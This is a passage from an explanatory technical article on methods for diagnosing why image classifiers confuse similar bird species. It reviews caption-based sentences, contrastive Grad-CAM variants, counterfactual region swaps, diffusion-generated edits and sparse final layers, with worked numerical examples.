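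Guo and colleagues tested whole sentences with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of reference texts, in this case the human captions. The sentences scored 0.415 for correct predictions and 0.381 for wrong ones. The researchers had expected such a gap because errors should involve noisier features. But the captions describe the bird, not the network. If a classifier went wrong by relying on a long tail that was really there, a sentence mentioning a long tail would match the captions and still explain the error correctly. A sentence made only of visible traits that had no effect on the classifier's score would match them just as well.

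Guo and Farrell dropped all three tests from the revised version, which no longer mentions the cropping, and instead asked crowd workers to judge the attributes. The workers accepted 75.8% of the top five attributes in the sentences, ranging from 89.2% for the highest-ranked to 51.9% for the fifth. They accepted 76.3% when the network's prediction was correct and 73.8% when it was wrong, so a reader could hardly tell from a sentence's accuracy whether the predicted species was right. In a separate question, 41.5% of users preferred the sentences to heat maps.

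### Why the sentences don't establish a cause

These tests check whether the words fit the picture, but not whether the trait in the sentence changed the prediction, because the link between filters and attributes is a correlation in the training photographs. In the invented example, filter B could actually respond to the black line through the eye. If the birds in photographs 2 and 3 had both the line and a long tail, and nobody wrote about the line, every number in the tables would be the same and the sentence would still contain "long tail".

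Results from the revised version suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Guo and Farrell found "black crown" among the ten leading attributes of 179 filters, more than any other phrase, and it was also the most frequent attribute in the captions. TF-IDF lowers the weight of common phrases, but a phrase with more photographs also has more feature values to add up. All 179 filters may respond to black crowns, but some may have the name only because the phrase is so common.

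The captions also limit which causes the explanations can identify. They describe birds, so the list of attributes has few suitable phrases for blur, a lawn or a hidden breast, and the sentence presents any cause of an error as a trait of the bird. For example, it explained an error on a poor photograph as "blue head", and Guo and colleagues had to look at the picture to see that its quality was low. Cropping also removed most of the background, so the study was unlikely to reveal whether a classifier had learned to associate lawns with Chipping Sparrows.

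Nobody tested the diagnoses by altering the network. For the tree sparrow, the obvious test would have been to turn down the filters named "long tail" and see whether the Chipping Sparrow's lead shrank. In the revised version of the paper, Guo and Farrell did delete filters one at a time, without retraining, but they did so to measure how much each filter mattered to the network as a whole. Deleting one usually changed the number of correct predictions by no more than about five. Because many filters share a name, testing a diagnosis would probably mean turning down dozens of them at once.

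### Sentences from a separate model

Guo and colleagues at least took their attributes from the classifier's own filters and weights. An older approach trains a second model to write the sentence. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, gave a recurrent network, which produces text one word at a time, the image features from a bird classifier and the label that the classifier had predicted. It learned from CUB's captions in two ways. One part of the training taught it to reproduce the captions, so that the text would fit the picture. The other part rewarded a sentence w by

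R(w) = p(C|w)

which is the probability that a text classifier, reading only the sentence, assigns to the right species C. This pushed the model towards traits that distinguish species. The captions themselves were short on such traits, since the text classifier could name the species from a human caption only 22% of the time. Guo and colleagues drew their attributes from captions of the same kind, which may be one reason the sparrows' field marks never came up.

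Hendricks and colleagues presented these sentences as "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits a model's output, rather than "introspection", which explains how the model reached that output. They chose justification because it would be more useful to people who don't know how such systems work. Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five models for 91 photographs. The full model came first with an average rank of 2.78, where 1 is best, and a model that described the image without being given the label averaged 3.11.

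These explanations are hard to use for finding errors because the text model uses the predicted label to write them. When Hendricks and colleagues deliberately labelled a photograph of a Cliff Swallow as a Painted Bunting, a brightly coloured finch-like bird, the model described the swallow as having a red belly and a blue head. A misclassification has the same effect because it also gives the text model a wrong label. If such a system had called the Seaside Sparrow a Blue Grosbeak, "blue head" could have appeared in the sentence even if the classifier had not responded to anything blue.

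*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addresses explanations that mention attributes typical of a species but absent from the photograph. The system generates 100 candidate sentences, looks for each phrase in the image, and uses a "phrase-critic" to choose the sentence that fits best. The critic learned from captions with deliberate mistakes, such as a yellow beak in place of a yellow belly. In a human evaluation on 2,000 photographs, the share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose from 52.10% to 61.97%. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures, 51.49% and 59.67%.) The system still described a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

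This makes the sentences describe the picture more accurately, but not necessarily how the classifier made its decision. It could even make a misleading explanation harder to notice, since readers can no longer spot it by its false traits. Hendricks and colleagues themselves called the output a rationalisation.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that writes sentences about missing traits, such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." Guo and colleagues' template could not do this. The system collects typical phrases for the other species, finds the one that fits the photograph least, and negates it. This helps when an ordinary description fits two species. For example, "a yellow bird with black wings and a pointed black beak" describes a Blue-winged Warbler but could also fit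 a Common Yellowthroat. Adding that the bird has no black face identifies it as the warbler.

The negated phrase contradicted the human descriptions of the photograph in 7.37% of cases, compared with 16.26% when the system picked a phrase at random. Hendricks and colleagues again stated that the text was not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. The text could also mislead someone using it to debug a confusion. If a branch hid the tree sparrow's breast, the system might write that the bird has no breast spot, when the photograph just doesn't show one.

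### Building the attributes into the classifier

Another option is to make the classifier use predicted attributes in its decision. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the Model Looking At?*, trained networks to predict CUB's 312 attributes along with the species, and fed the predicted attributes into the species score. To explain a prediction, the system measures how sensitive the score is to each attribute and puts the top three into a sentence. The words are therefore directly connected to the decision. The method also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, from 83.27% to 83.96%.

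The attributes only partly determine the predicted species, because an ordinary species prediction also feeds into the final score. A cue that bypasses the attributes can therefore change the prediction without appearing in the sentence. The attribute labels are also the same for every photograph of a species, so a network can learn to predict "black head" for a bird whose head is out of view.

Xu and colleagues also examined two errors. In one, their network mistook a Sooty Albatross for a Black-footed Albatross, and the sentence listed a solid tail, grey wings and a hooked seabird bill. Both species have these traits, so Xu and colleagues concluded that the network had relied on the similarities and ignored the differences. In the other, the network mistook a Baltimore Oriole for an American Goldfinch because of a yellow throat, a multi-coloured wing and a yellow belly. Xu and colleagues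 did not blame the network, because the oriole's black head, its most distinctive trait, was not visible. As with the poor photograph of the sparrow, people had to look at the picture to find this cause, because the sentence listed only the traits that were still visible.

### Verbal explanations in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods no longer need captions for each photograph. Many use CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, where a picture and a phrase with similar meanings lie close together. A simple approach translates a classifier's features into this space and picks the nearest phrases. But the nearest phrase describes whatever is prominent in the picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which this approach explained a "cat" prediction with "cushions".

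Their own method, TEXTER, first finds the six internal units that contributed most to the prediction. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates those units and looks for phrases close to that image. For the cat, it produced "whisker spots". Like Guo and colleagues' method, TEXTER starts from the units that raised the class score, but it names them using the generated image instead of captions of whole photographs.

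The same researchers criticised TEXTER a few months later. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, pointed out that similarity in CLIP's space is still a correlation. TEXTER had explained a prediction of "brambling", a kind of finch, by seeds on the ground. Their new method, FaithTrace, ranks phrases by their effect on the class score. For each of 130 candidate phrases, it works out the direction in which the classifier's features would have to move to become more like the phrase. It then calculates how fast the class's logit rises in that direction. If the classifier ends in a linear layer with weights a₁ to aₙ for class A, and the direction has components v₁ to vₙ, the phrase's influence is

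I(A) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

For the brambling, the top phrase was "orange mottled plumage", which does distinguish the species.

This is closer to a cause than anything in the 2018 study, but it measures what would raise the score rather than what did raise it in this photograph. In the invented sparrow network with four named features, a phrase for the breast spot would have ranked high because the spot had the largest weight for the tree sparrow, even though it added little to the score. FaithTrace also ranks phrases by their effect on one class, so it would have to use the difference between the two classes' weights to give a contrastive explanation.

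Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified ImageNet photographs per network. With a ResNet-50, 0.7% of its phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the predicted class's score, compared with 18.3% for TEXTER and 71.3% for randomly chosen candidates. FaithTrace was bound to do well because it chooses phrases using the same quantity that the test measures. The comparison is more informative about the older methods, whose phrases often pointed in a direction that lowered the score of the prediction they were supposed to explain.

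In one error, the network classified a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as the reason, while the other methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues concluded that the network had relied on the background. Unlike Guo and colleagues' attributes, the candidate phrases could describe a habitat, so an explanation could mention the background. But a language model wrote 100 of the 130 candidates from the class name alone, and a phrase about wetlands could score well for the heron class in almost any photograph. Putting the jay on a different background would have shown whether the wetland caused the error.

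Other researchers test explanations by changing the network's internal state. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a sentence generator for classifiers that take both images and text. Training includes swapping parts of the internal state between inputs, which is meant to make the explanations reflect how the classifier works and not just its inputs. Like the 2016 system, *CAuSE* uses a separately trained generator, but its training ties the generator to the classifier's internal states.

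*Why Fake?* (2026) applies a similar swap to concepts in a detector of faked images. It replaced the concept values in one image's internal representation with those of another image, and the detector then gave the other image's prediction 87.34% of the time. The intervention succeeded on 99.8% of misclassified samples. The same swap might be less reliable for sparrows, because naming one of 200 birds involves far more possible answers than deciding whether an image is fake.

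Multimodal models can explain their own answers without a separate writer, but their explanations may still be unfaithful. One test changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) describes a version that inserts a word into the question. If the word changes the answer but the explanation omits it, the explanation is unfaithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to images by removing an object. Across eight open models, when removing the object affected the answer, explanations written after the answer mentioned the object more consistently than reasoning written before it.

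For the tree sparrow, the equivalent test would be to paint out the line through the eye. If the label changed and the original explanation mentioned only a long tail, the explanation would have left out a trait that affected the label. An explanation that mentioned the line would pass but could still be wrong about other traits, since the test covers only the trait the researchers chose to remove.

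## Heat maps and image edits that compare two classes

Painting out the line through a sparrow's eye tests a trait that someone already suspects. A heat map scores every part of the photograph, so it can reveal features that nobody suspected or mentioned in a caption. When two species look alike, though, an ordinary heat map highlights everything that supports the predicted species, and most of that supports the other species just as well.

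### Why Grad-CAM maps of similar species look alike

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is one of the most widely used heat map methods. It weights each filter by how strongly the class score reacts to it. Let F(k,i,j) be the response of filter k in grid cell (i,j), Z the number of cells, and z(c) the logit of class c. The weight of filter k is then the average gradient:

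α(k,c) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂z(c)/∂F(k,i,j), summed over all cells (i,j)

The map adds up the filters' responses with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(c,i,j) = max(0, Σ α(k,c) × F(k,i,j)), summed over all filters k

Suppose the network averages each feature map over its Z cells and feeds the averages into a final linear layer, where w(k,c) is the weight from filter k to class c. Raising the response in one cell by 1 raises the filter's average by 1/Z and the logit by w(k,c)/Z. This is the same for every cell, so α(k,c) equals w(k,c)/Z. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer therefore uses the classifier's weights, scaled by the constant 1/Z.

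Two classes with nearly equal weights must therefore get nearly equal maps. To check how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of a fixed CLIP image encoder and measured how similar the weights were for every pair of classes. Most pairs had little similarity, but each class had a few others with very similar weights. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are one such pair. Both maps covered the blue body, although the birds differ mainly in their wings.

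*CASE* (2025) proposes a quick check for this problem. It makes heat maps of the same photograph for several labels and measures how much their highest-scoring regions overlap. If the maps for the predicted and true species overlap almost completely, neither map can explain why the network predicted the wrong species.

### Subtracting the other species' score

The remedy is to map the difference between the two logits, in which shared evidence cancels out:

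z(c) − z(d) = Σ [w(k,c) − w(k,d)] × f(k) + [b(c) − b(d)]

Here f(k) is the average response of filter k, and b(c) and b(d) are the biases, the constants that many networks add for each class. Because f(k) is an average over the grid, the sum is also the average over all cells of

D(i,j) = Σ [w(k,c) − w(k,d)] × F(k,i,j)

D is a heat map of the gap between the two species' scores. Its values account for the whole gap except the difference in bias, which can't appear on a map because it is the same for every photograph and has no location. A network trained on far more Chipping Sparrows than tree sparrows might learn a bias towards Chipping Sparrows, and someone looking only at heat maps would miss it.

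Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM to

z(c) − γ × z(d)

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. The weight of each filter becomes α(k,c) − γ × α(k,d). The method needs no photograph of class d, only its weights in the final layer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three filters respond respectively to a grosbeak's blue back, blue breast and brown wing bars. Their weights are (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) for the Blue Grosbeak and (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for the Grandala. Grad-CAM uses the grosbeak's weights unchanged, so the wing bars get 23% of the total weight. With γ = 0.6, the weights become (0.36, 0.32, 0.44), and the wing bars' share rises to 39%. With γ = 1, they become (0, 0, 0.4), leaving weight only on the wing bars.

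Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default, which is a compromise, as a little algebra shows:

z(c) − γ × z(d) = (1 − γ) × z(c) + γ × [z(c) − z(d)]

At γ = 0.6, the map is based on 40% of the ordinary class score and 60% of the difference. This keeps the outline of the bird visible but also some of the evidence that the two classes share.

Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps does not give the same result, because Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values from each map. Zhang and colleagues found that the subtraction produced noisy maps.

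### Applying the comparison to an error

To explain an error, c should be the predicted species and d the true one. The invented tree sparrow that a network labelled as a Chipping Sparrow shows how much the choice of γ matters. The table gives each feature's contribution to the quantity that the map explains:

| Feature | Chipping score alone (γ = 0) | γ = 0.6 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish crown | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
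| Pale breast | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Black line through the eye | 2.1 | 1.74 | 1.5 |
| Spot on the breast | 0.0 | −0.48 | −0.8 |

At the default setting, the crown still contributes more than the line through the eye, although the crown had no effect on which of the two species scored higher. Only γ = 1 gives the actual difference between the two species' scores. The default also averages the comparisons with three similar classes, which helps describe what sets a species apart but makes it harder to explain one particular confusion. For debugging, it makes more sense to compare the predicted species with only the true one, at γ = 1.

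The negative value for the breast spot disappears from this map because the method sets negative totals to zero. Reversing the subtraction makes the value positive, so the spot appears. Zhang and colleagues found that this reversal located traits of the similar species in the photograph. In the sparrow example, the reversed map would show the breast spot as weak evidence for the correct answer.

Neither map can show a field mark that the network did not respond to. If a branch had hidden the breast spot, or if no filter had learned to detect such spots, the response would be zero and the breast would stay dark in both maps. Someone would have to examine the photograph to tell which had happened.

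Like any heat map, this one shows only where the evidence was. To narrow down what the evidence was, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the map with one that CLIP makes from the text of an attribute. They picked the three attributes that differ most between two CUB species and had CLIP locate each one by comparing its text with the word "bird". In one of their examples, the classifier's map matched the map for the bird's crest. This match makes it more plausible that the classifier used the crest, but its map would match that of any other attribute in the same place equally well.

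*DiffGradCAM* (2025) can subtract either the average logit of all the other classes or the highest of them, rather than the logit of one chosen species. On CUB, the average would cover 199 species, most of which are unlikely to be mistaken for a sparrow. The highest logit is better suited to explaining a confusion between two species, provided that the runner-up is the true species.

### How much the maps improve

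Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on CUB with the CLIP-based classifier:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (higher is better) | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Relative confidence drop, top 5% of pixels masked (higher is better) | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Localisation is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the box around the bird. The increase means Finer-CAM puts less weight on the background. It doesn't mean the map highlights the right field mark, since a map that lit up the whole bird evenly and nothing else would get a perfect score.

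The relative confidence drop measures how much the target species' lead over the most similar species shrinks when a heat map's top pixels are masked, which is closer to Finer-CAM's purpose. The lead shrank by 10.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 11.2 with Finer-CAM, a modest gain.

The choice of comparison class also helps to explain the gain. On Birds-525, a dataset of 525 species, Grad-CAM's relative drop was 0.174. Comparing the target with the network's second choice raised this to 0.198, but using the third choice gave 0.178 and the fourth 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second choice directly optimises relative drop. The deletion score, which tracks only the target's own confidence as pixels are removed, did not change on CUB.

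The classifier was right on only 58.4% of CUB photographs, but Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for the ones it got wrong, so these figures give little information about its errors. In their examples of failure, Grad-CAM highlighted large areas outside the animal, Finer-CAM did no better, and the classifier was often wrong. The researchers treat these as cases where the method can't interpret the decision. It is also possible that some of the maps were correct and the classifier had relied on the background.

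A coarse grid limits all such maps. With 7 × 7 cells, each cell covers about 2% of the image, which can be more than a small bird's whole bill. In *Simplified Concrete Dropout*, Korsch, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2023) avoid the grid by searching for a mask directly on the pixels. They look for the smallest region that destroys the class score when blurred and the smallest region that preserves it when everything else is blurred. Their score is the log-odds of the class, log[p/(1 − p)]. When only two species have appreciable probability, this equals the difference between their logits, so the search compares the two species even though only one is specified.

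### Swapping regions between photographs

None of these maps shows what the network would have needed to see instead. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take this from a second photograph. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with the photograph to explain, the query, which the network labels as class c. Choose another class c′ and a photograph that the network labels as c′, the distractor.
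2. Run both through the convolutional layers. In the network that Goyal and colleagues used for CUB, this turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 512 feature values in every cell.
3. Copy one cell of the distractor over one cell of the query, pass the edited grid through the rest of the network, and note the log-probability of c′. Repeat this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells.
4. Keep the swap that gives c′ the highest log-probability. If the label has not changed to c′, search again among the remaining cells.

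In mathematical form, the edited features are

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where f(I) and f(I′) are the grids of the query and the distractor. The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, P rearranges the distractor's cells, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The goal is to change the label with as few 1s as possible.

Step 4 makes the search greedy because it picks the best single swap each time and never revisits earlier choices. The method can therefore miss a smaller edit whose swaps work only in combination, but testing even every pair of swaps would mean trying about 2.8 million combinations.

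On CUB, the label changed after an average of 7.4 swaps when c′ was a random species and 5.3 when it was the species with the most similar attributes. Even 5.3 swaps replace about a tenth of the grid. The first cell chosen in the query stayed the same 78% of the time when Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same species c′, but only 42% of the time when they switched to another species. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the pair of species, as it should.

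When the method is used to explain an error, c′ is the true species. Goyal and colleagues' network labelled a Red-winged Blackbird as a Bronzed Cowbird, and the method copied in a red wing spot from another blackbird. The spot was not clearly visible in the query, which Goyal and colleagues thought was probably why the network misclassified the bird. A heat map of the query could not have pointed to this cause, because it can only highlight what is visible in the image.

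But the swap shows what would have been enough to correct the label, not what caused the error. A bright red wing spot is such strong evidence for a Red-winged Blackbird that adding one would probably raise that class's score in almost any photograph of a dark bird. The same swap could rank first whether the original spot was hidden, blurred, or visible but too weakly detected by the network. In this case, people could see that the spot was unclear, and the diagnosis relied heavily on that observation.

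The edited bird can also be unlike any real one. The search placed 97% of the chosen regions on the birds, but the two regions in a swap showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues illustrate their edits with composite photographs, but the network classified a grid of features from the two birds, not the composites. That combination of features did not occur in training and may not correspond to any possible photograph.

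### Keeping the swaps sensible

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende and colleagues, 2022) restricts swaps to regions that match in meaning, such as a head for a head. It also draws on several distractor photographs, which makes a suitable match more likely. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) compared this method with Goyal and colleagues' original on CUB. The first swap usually paired different body parts under both methods, matching the same part 36.1% of the time with the newer method and 11.5% with the original.

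Zhang, Yin and Lee further restrict swaps to the area within the animal's outline. This speeds up the search and makes the results easier to understand, but it also prevents the method from identifying the background as a cause of confusion, and the background is one of the main causes. If the network had taken a lawn as evidence for a Chipping Sparrow, the method would still have to swap some part of the bird, and the explanation would make the network's decision look more sensible than it was.

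The same three researchers designed another method specifically for misclassified photographs. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) scores each cell of the grid by damping the features around it and recording how much the prediction weakens. It then replaces the most influential cell with a similar one from 20 correctly classified photographs that also raises the true class's score, and repeats this until the predicted label is correct. Comparing the features before and after gives two maps, one of regions that supported the wrong species and one of regions that restored the correct one.

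In one case the network labelled a Cactus Wren as a Geococcyx, the genus of the roadrunners. The first map marked the head and the second marked the area around the feet. Zhang, Yin and Lee conclude that these regions explain the error. But the feet are a surprising place to look for the difference between a wren and a roadrunner, and the area around them may well include the perch. We can't tell from the second map whether the network used the feet or what the bird was standing on.

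The method did well on two common tests. The insertion test starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and measures how quickly the class score recovers. The deletion test blurs the pixels in the same order and measures how quickly the score falls. On CUB with a ResNet-50, the method scored 43.02% for insertion (higher is better) and 10.27% for deletion (lower is better), compared with 36.43% and 18.61% for Grad-CAM. Both tests follow the score of a single class, so a map that marked features shared by the two species would also score well.

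### Combining maps instead of searching

Exhaustive swapping is slow. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, get a similar pair of regions by multiplying three heat maps of the query:

d = a(A) × [max a(B) − a(B)] × a(s)

The first factor is the map for the predicted class A. The second is large where the map for the other class, B, is weak. The third is a map of the network's confidence s, which gives more weight to regions where the classification is easy. The method swaps the roles of A and B to get the matching region in a photograph of class B.

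The sparrow example shows why Wang and Vasconcelos wanted a third map. Suppose the first two maps held each feature's contribution to the logits. The crown adds 6.0 to both species, and 6.0 is also the highest value for the tree sparrow, so its product is 6.0 × (6.0 − 6.0) = 0. The line through the eye gets 2.1 × (6.0 − 0.6) = 11.3. But the pale breast still gets 2.0 × (6.0 − 2.0) = 8.0, even though it adds 2.0 to both species and so has no effect on the gap. Unlike subtraction, multiplication doesn't reliably cancel shared evidence, so the confidence map has to compensate.

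Wang and Vasconcelos tested whether the chosen regions fell on body parts that differ between the two species, according to CUB's attributes. For pairs that a small network tends to confuse, 64% of the parts SCOUT selected on one network were correct, against 56% for Goyal and colleagues' method. On a second network, the figures were 60% and 57%. SCOUT was also more than 1,000 times faster than their method on the first network and more than 50 times faster on the second.

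SCOUT reached 84% and 81% for random pairs, but a region on a randomly chosen part would be right roughly 80% of the time, because the test counted the most dissimilar 80% of all combinations of part and species pair as correct. The test also scores explanations by whether they point to a real difference between the birds. If a network had confused two species because it relied on the wrong part, a faithful map would lose marks for pointing to that part.

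### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Both groups also tested their explanations by using them to teach people. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, 26 machine learning graduate students learned to distinguish pairs of bird species. Each session covered one pair, with nine training and five test photographs. When students chose the wrong species during training, they got feedback in one of three forms. They then classified the birds in the test photographs from memory.

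| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching regions from the swap method | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM map | 74.29% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |

The differences were too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Goyal and colleagues could claim an advantage over no explanation at only an 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and over Grad-CAM at only 51%. In a smaller study with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, the scores were 72.4% with the swaps and 61.7% without an explanation.

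Wang and Vasconcelos pointed out that the students could see the whole photograph, so they might have learned from cues outside the marked regions. In their own version, they darkened everything except the highlighted parts and chose two warblers that colour alone does not distinguish. Before training, all the students answered "Don't know". After ten pairs of photographs, students who had seen only the highlighted parts classified 95% of the test birds correctly, compared with 77% for those who had seen the whole images and 60% for those who had seen randomly chosen regions.

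This is better evidence that the regions contained useful differences between the species, but it isn't evidence that they explain a network's mistakes, because regions taken from a field guide might have taught the students just as well.

### Generating a new photograph

A generative model can edit the bird itself, which avoids the problem of heads replaced by legs. A classifier's label can flip after changes too small for anyone to see, known as adversarial changes, which explain nothing to a person. The simplest editing method, changing the pixels directly to raise the other species' score, can produce such changes. Most recent methods therefore use a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. The method adds noise to the photograph, and the model then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the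 other class.

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts what the classifier can change. It finds the filters with the strongest influence on the target class, keeps, for example, 20 of them, and sets the gradient through all the others to zero. It can also limit each filter to the part of the image where that filter matters most. The method shows typical image patches for each chosen filter alongside the edited photograph, so a reader can see what changed and where.

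In one example from Motzkus and colleagues, the network classified a brambling as a junco, a small grey-and-white bird of the sparrow family. The edit that changed the label to brambling gave the bird an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a blue-grey head. They concluded that the photograph showed a rare form of the brambling without the features the network needed, and that either the dataset or the model should change. The missing orange is a reasonable clue because it is a real field mark. But they did not add photographs of similar bramblings to the training set to see whether the error went away. The edit also could not show whether the bird lacked the colour or the photograph had failed to capture it.

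The restriction makes the edits easier to follow but less successful. With 20 filters, 82% to 85% of edited images got the intended label, depending on the network. An earlier diffusion method without the restriction reached 92% to 96% with the same choice of target classes, but it made larger changes. In an edit meant to turn a water ouzel into a sandpiper, it generated a second bird, upside down, from the upper part of the original.

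Motzkus and colleagues also lifted their restriction for the last 50 steps. They saw no meaningful change in the images, but the classifier accepted more of them as the target class. So in some cases the visible edit alone did not change the label, and details that nobody could see made the difference. Motzkus and colleagues argue that adversarial changes are unlikely in their method, because the diffusion model would have to reproduce them, but they don't rule them out. One check would be to paint only the orange chest onto the original photograph and classify it again.

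A generator can also add changes of its own, because it learned what bramblings look like from its own training. It may add a typical bill or forest along with the orange chest, even if the classifier ignores the bill and the background. Zhang, Yin and Lee warn that generated images can blend features of different classes in unpredictable ways. Some methods also use a third model. Motzkus and colleagues describe one that guides the edits with a second, more robust classifier, because the gradients of ordinary classifiers are hard to use. They note that the resulting features may come from the second classifier instead of the one under study.

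Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to keep the edits small. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a heat map to choose the only region the diffusion model can change. *MaskDiME* (2026) derives its masks from the classifier's gradients and adapts them to the image. Restricting the edit protects the rest of the photograph from needless changes, but it makes the explanation depend on the mask. If the mask covered features that two sparrows share, the generator would edit the wrong region. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users switch named concepts on and off.

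A single edit may also miss other ways of changing the label, so *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that a method should produce several different edits. Suppose that strengthening the tree sparrow's breast spot corrects the label, and so does removing the line through its eye. Someone who saw only the first edit might wrongly conclude that the eye line didn't matter.

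Not every generated counterfactual even involves the classifier that made the error. *FiRe* (2026) notes that several recent methods depend on text or other guidance from outside the classifier. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, go further and work out the edit from the photographs alone. They average the CLIP representations of each class and move a photograph in the direction

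Δc = average for the target class − average for the original class

In one butterfly example, an edit that turned a monarch into a viceroy added the black line across the wing that entomologists use to tell the two apart. People who trained with edits like this learned to distinguish the categories better than people who trained with unpaired photographs. The method used three classifiers only to pick the smallest edit that changed the label.

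This is useful for learning how two species differ, but it doesn't explain why a particular network confused them. The direction Δc would be the same for a network that relied on the black line and for one that had never learned to detect it. Δc would also include any other consistent difference between the two sets of photographs. If most of the viceroys were sitting on willows, the edit might add willow leaves as well as the line.

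## Tracing a confusion to features and concepts inside the network

The features inside a network explain its errors more directly than edited photographs do, because the final linear layer computes every class score from them. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and almost all of them slightly raise or lower every class score, so a full list of their contributions to one error explains very little. Some researchers shorten the list, while others build classifiers whose intermediate values come with names or example pictures.

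### A final layer small enough to examine

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep a trained network's features and replace only its final layer. They fit the new weights with the elastic net, a statistical method that can set most weights to exactly zero. In its simplest form, for predicting one number y, it looks for the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

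(1/2N) Σ (β₀ + xᵢ·β − yᵢ)² + λ [ ½(1 − α) Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ]

N is the number of training images, and xᵢ holds the features of image i. The first sum, over the images, measures the prediction errors. The sums in the brackets, over the features, penalise large weights. λ sets the penalty's strength, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts. To choose among classes, the method replaces the squared error with a measure of classification error.

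The absolute values produce the zeros. Suppose every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all weights but one stay fixed. Let rⱼ be the average product of feature j and whatever the other features leave unexplained. If rⱼ is positive, the best weight for feature j is

βⱼ = max(0, rⱼ − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.8, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if its rⱼ is above 0.08. For example, an rⱼ of 0.05 gives a weight of zero, and an rⱼ of 0.30 gives a weight of about 0.22.

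On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues could get by with only 20 to 30 features per class. They compared the accuracy of the standard and sparse layers when each could use only part of its features:

| Final layer | All features | Ten strongest only | All except the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

The standard layer labels images almost as well without its ten strongest features, so examining only those ten would miss much of what determines its labels. In the sparse layer, the ten strongest features determine the labels almost entirely.

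The features still have no names, so Wong and colleagues show each one as an artificial image that activates it strongly. They tested these images on crowd workers, who saw five features of an unnamed class and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the standard one. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

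### Setting a feature to zero

For each error, Wong and colleagues found the feature that contributed most to the wrong class's lead over the correct one. On ImageNet, setting this one feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse layer's errors. They repeated the test on a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. In that test, the change corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images.

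Crowd workers then looked at a sample of those 5,673 images without knowing the correct class or the wrong one. They compared each photograph with the artificial images for each class's strongest feature. They found the wrong class's feature in the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought the wrong class's feature matched the photograph better than the correct class's did.

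So the network had usually responded to a pattern that people could see too. But the sample contains only errors that could be corrected by setting one feature to zero. If the sample is representative of such errors, about 18% of this network's errors had a single decisive feature that the workers also recognised. Some of the labels may have been wrong too, and if a photograph actually showed the predicted class, its feature would match better.

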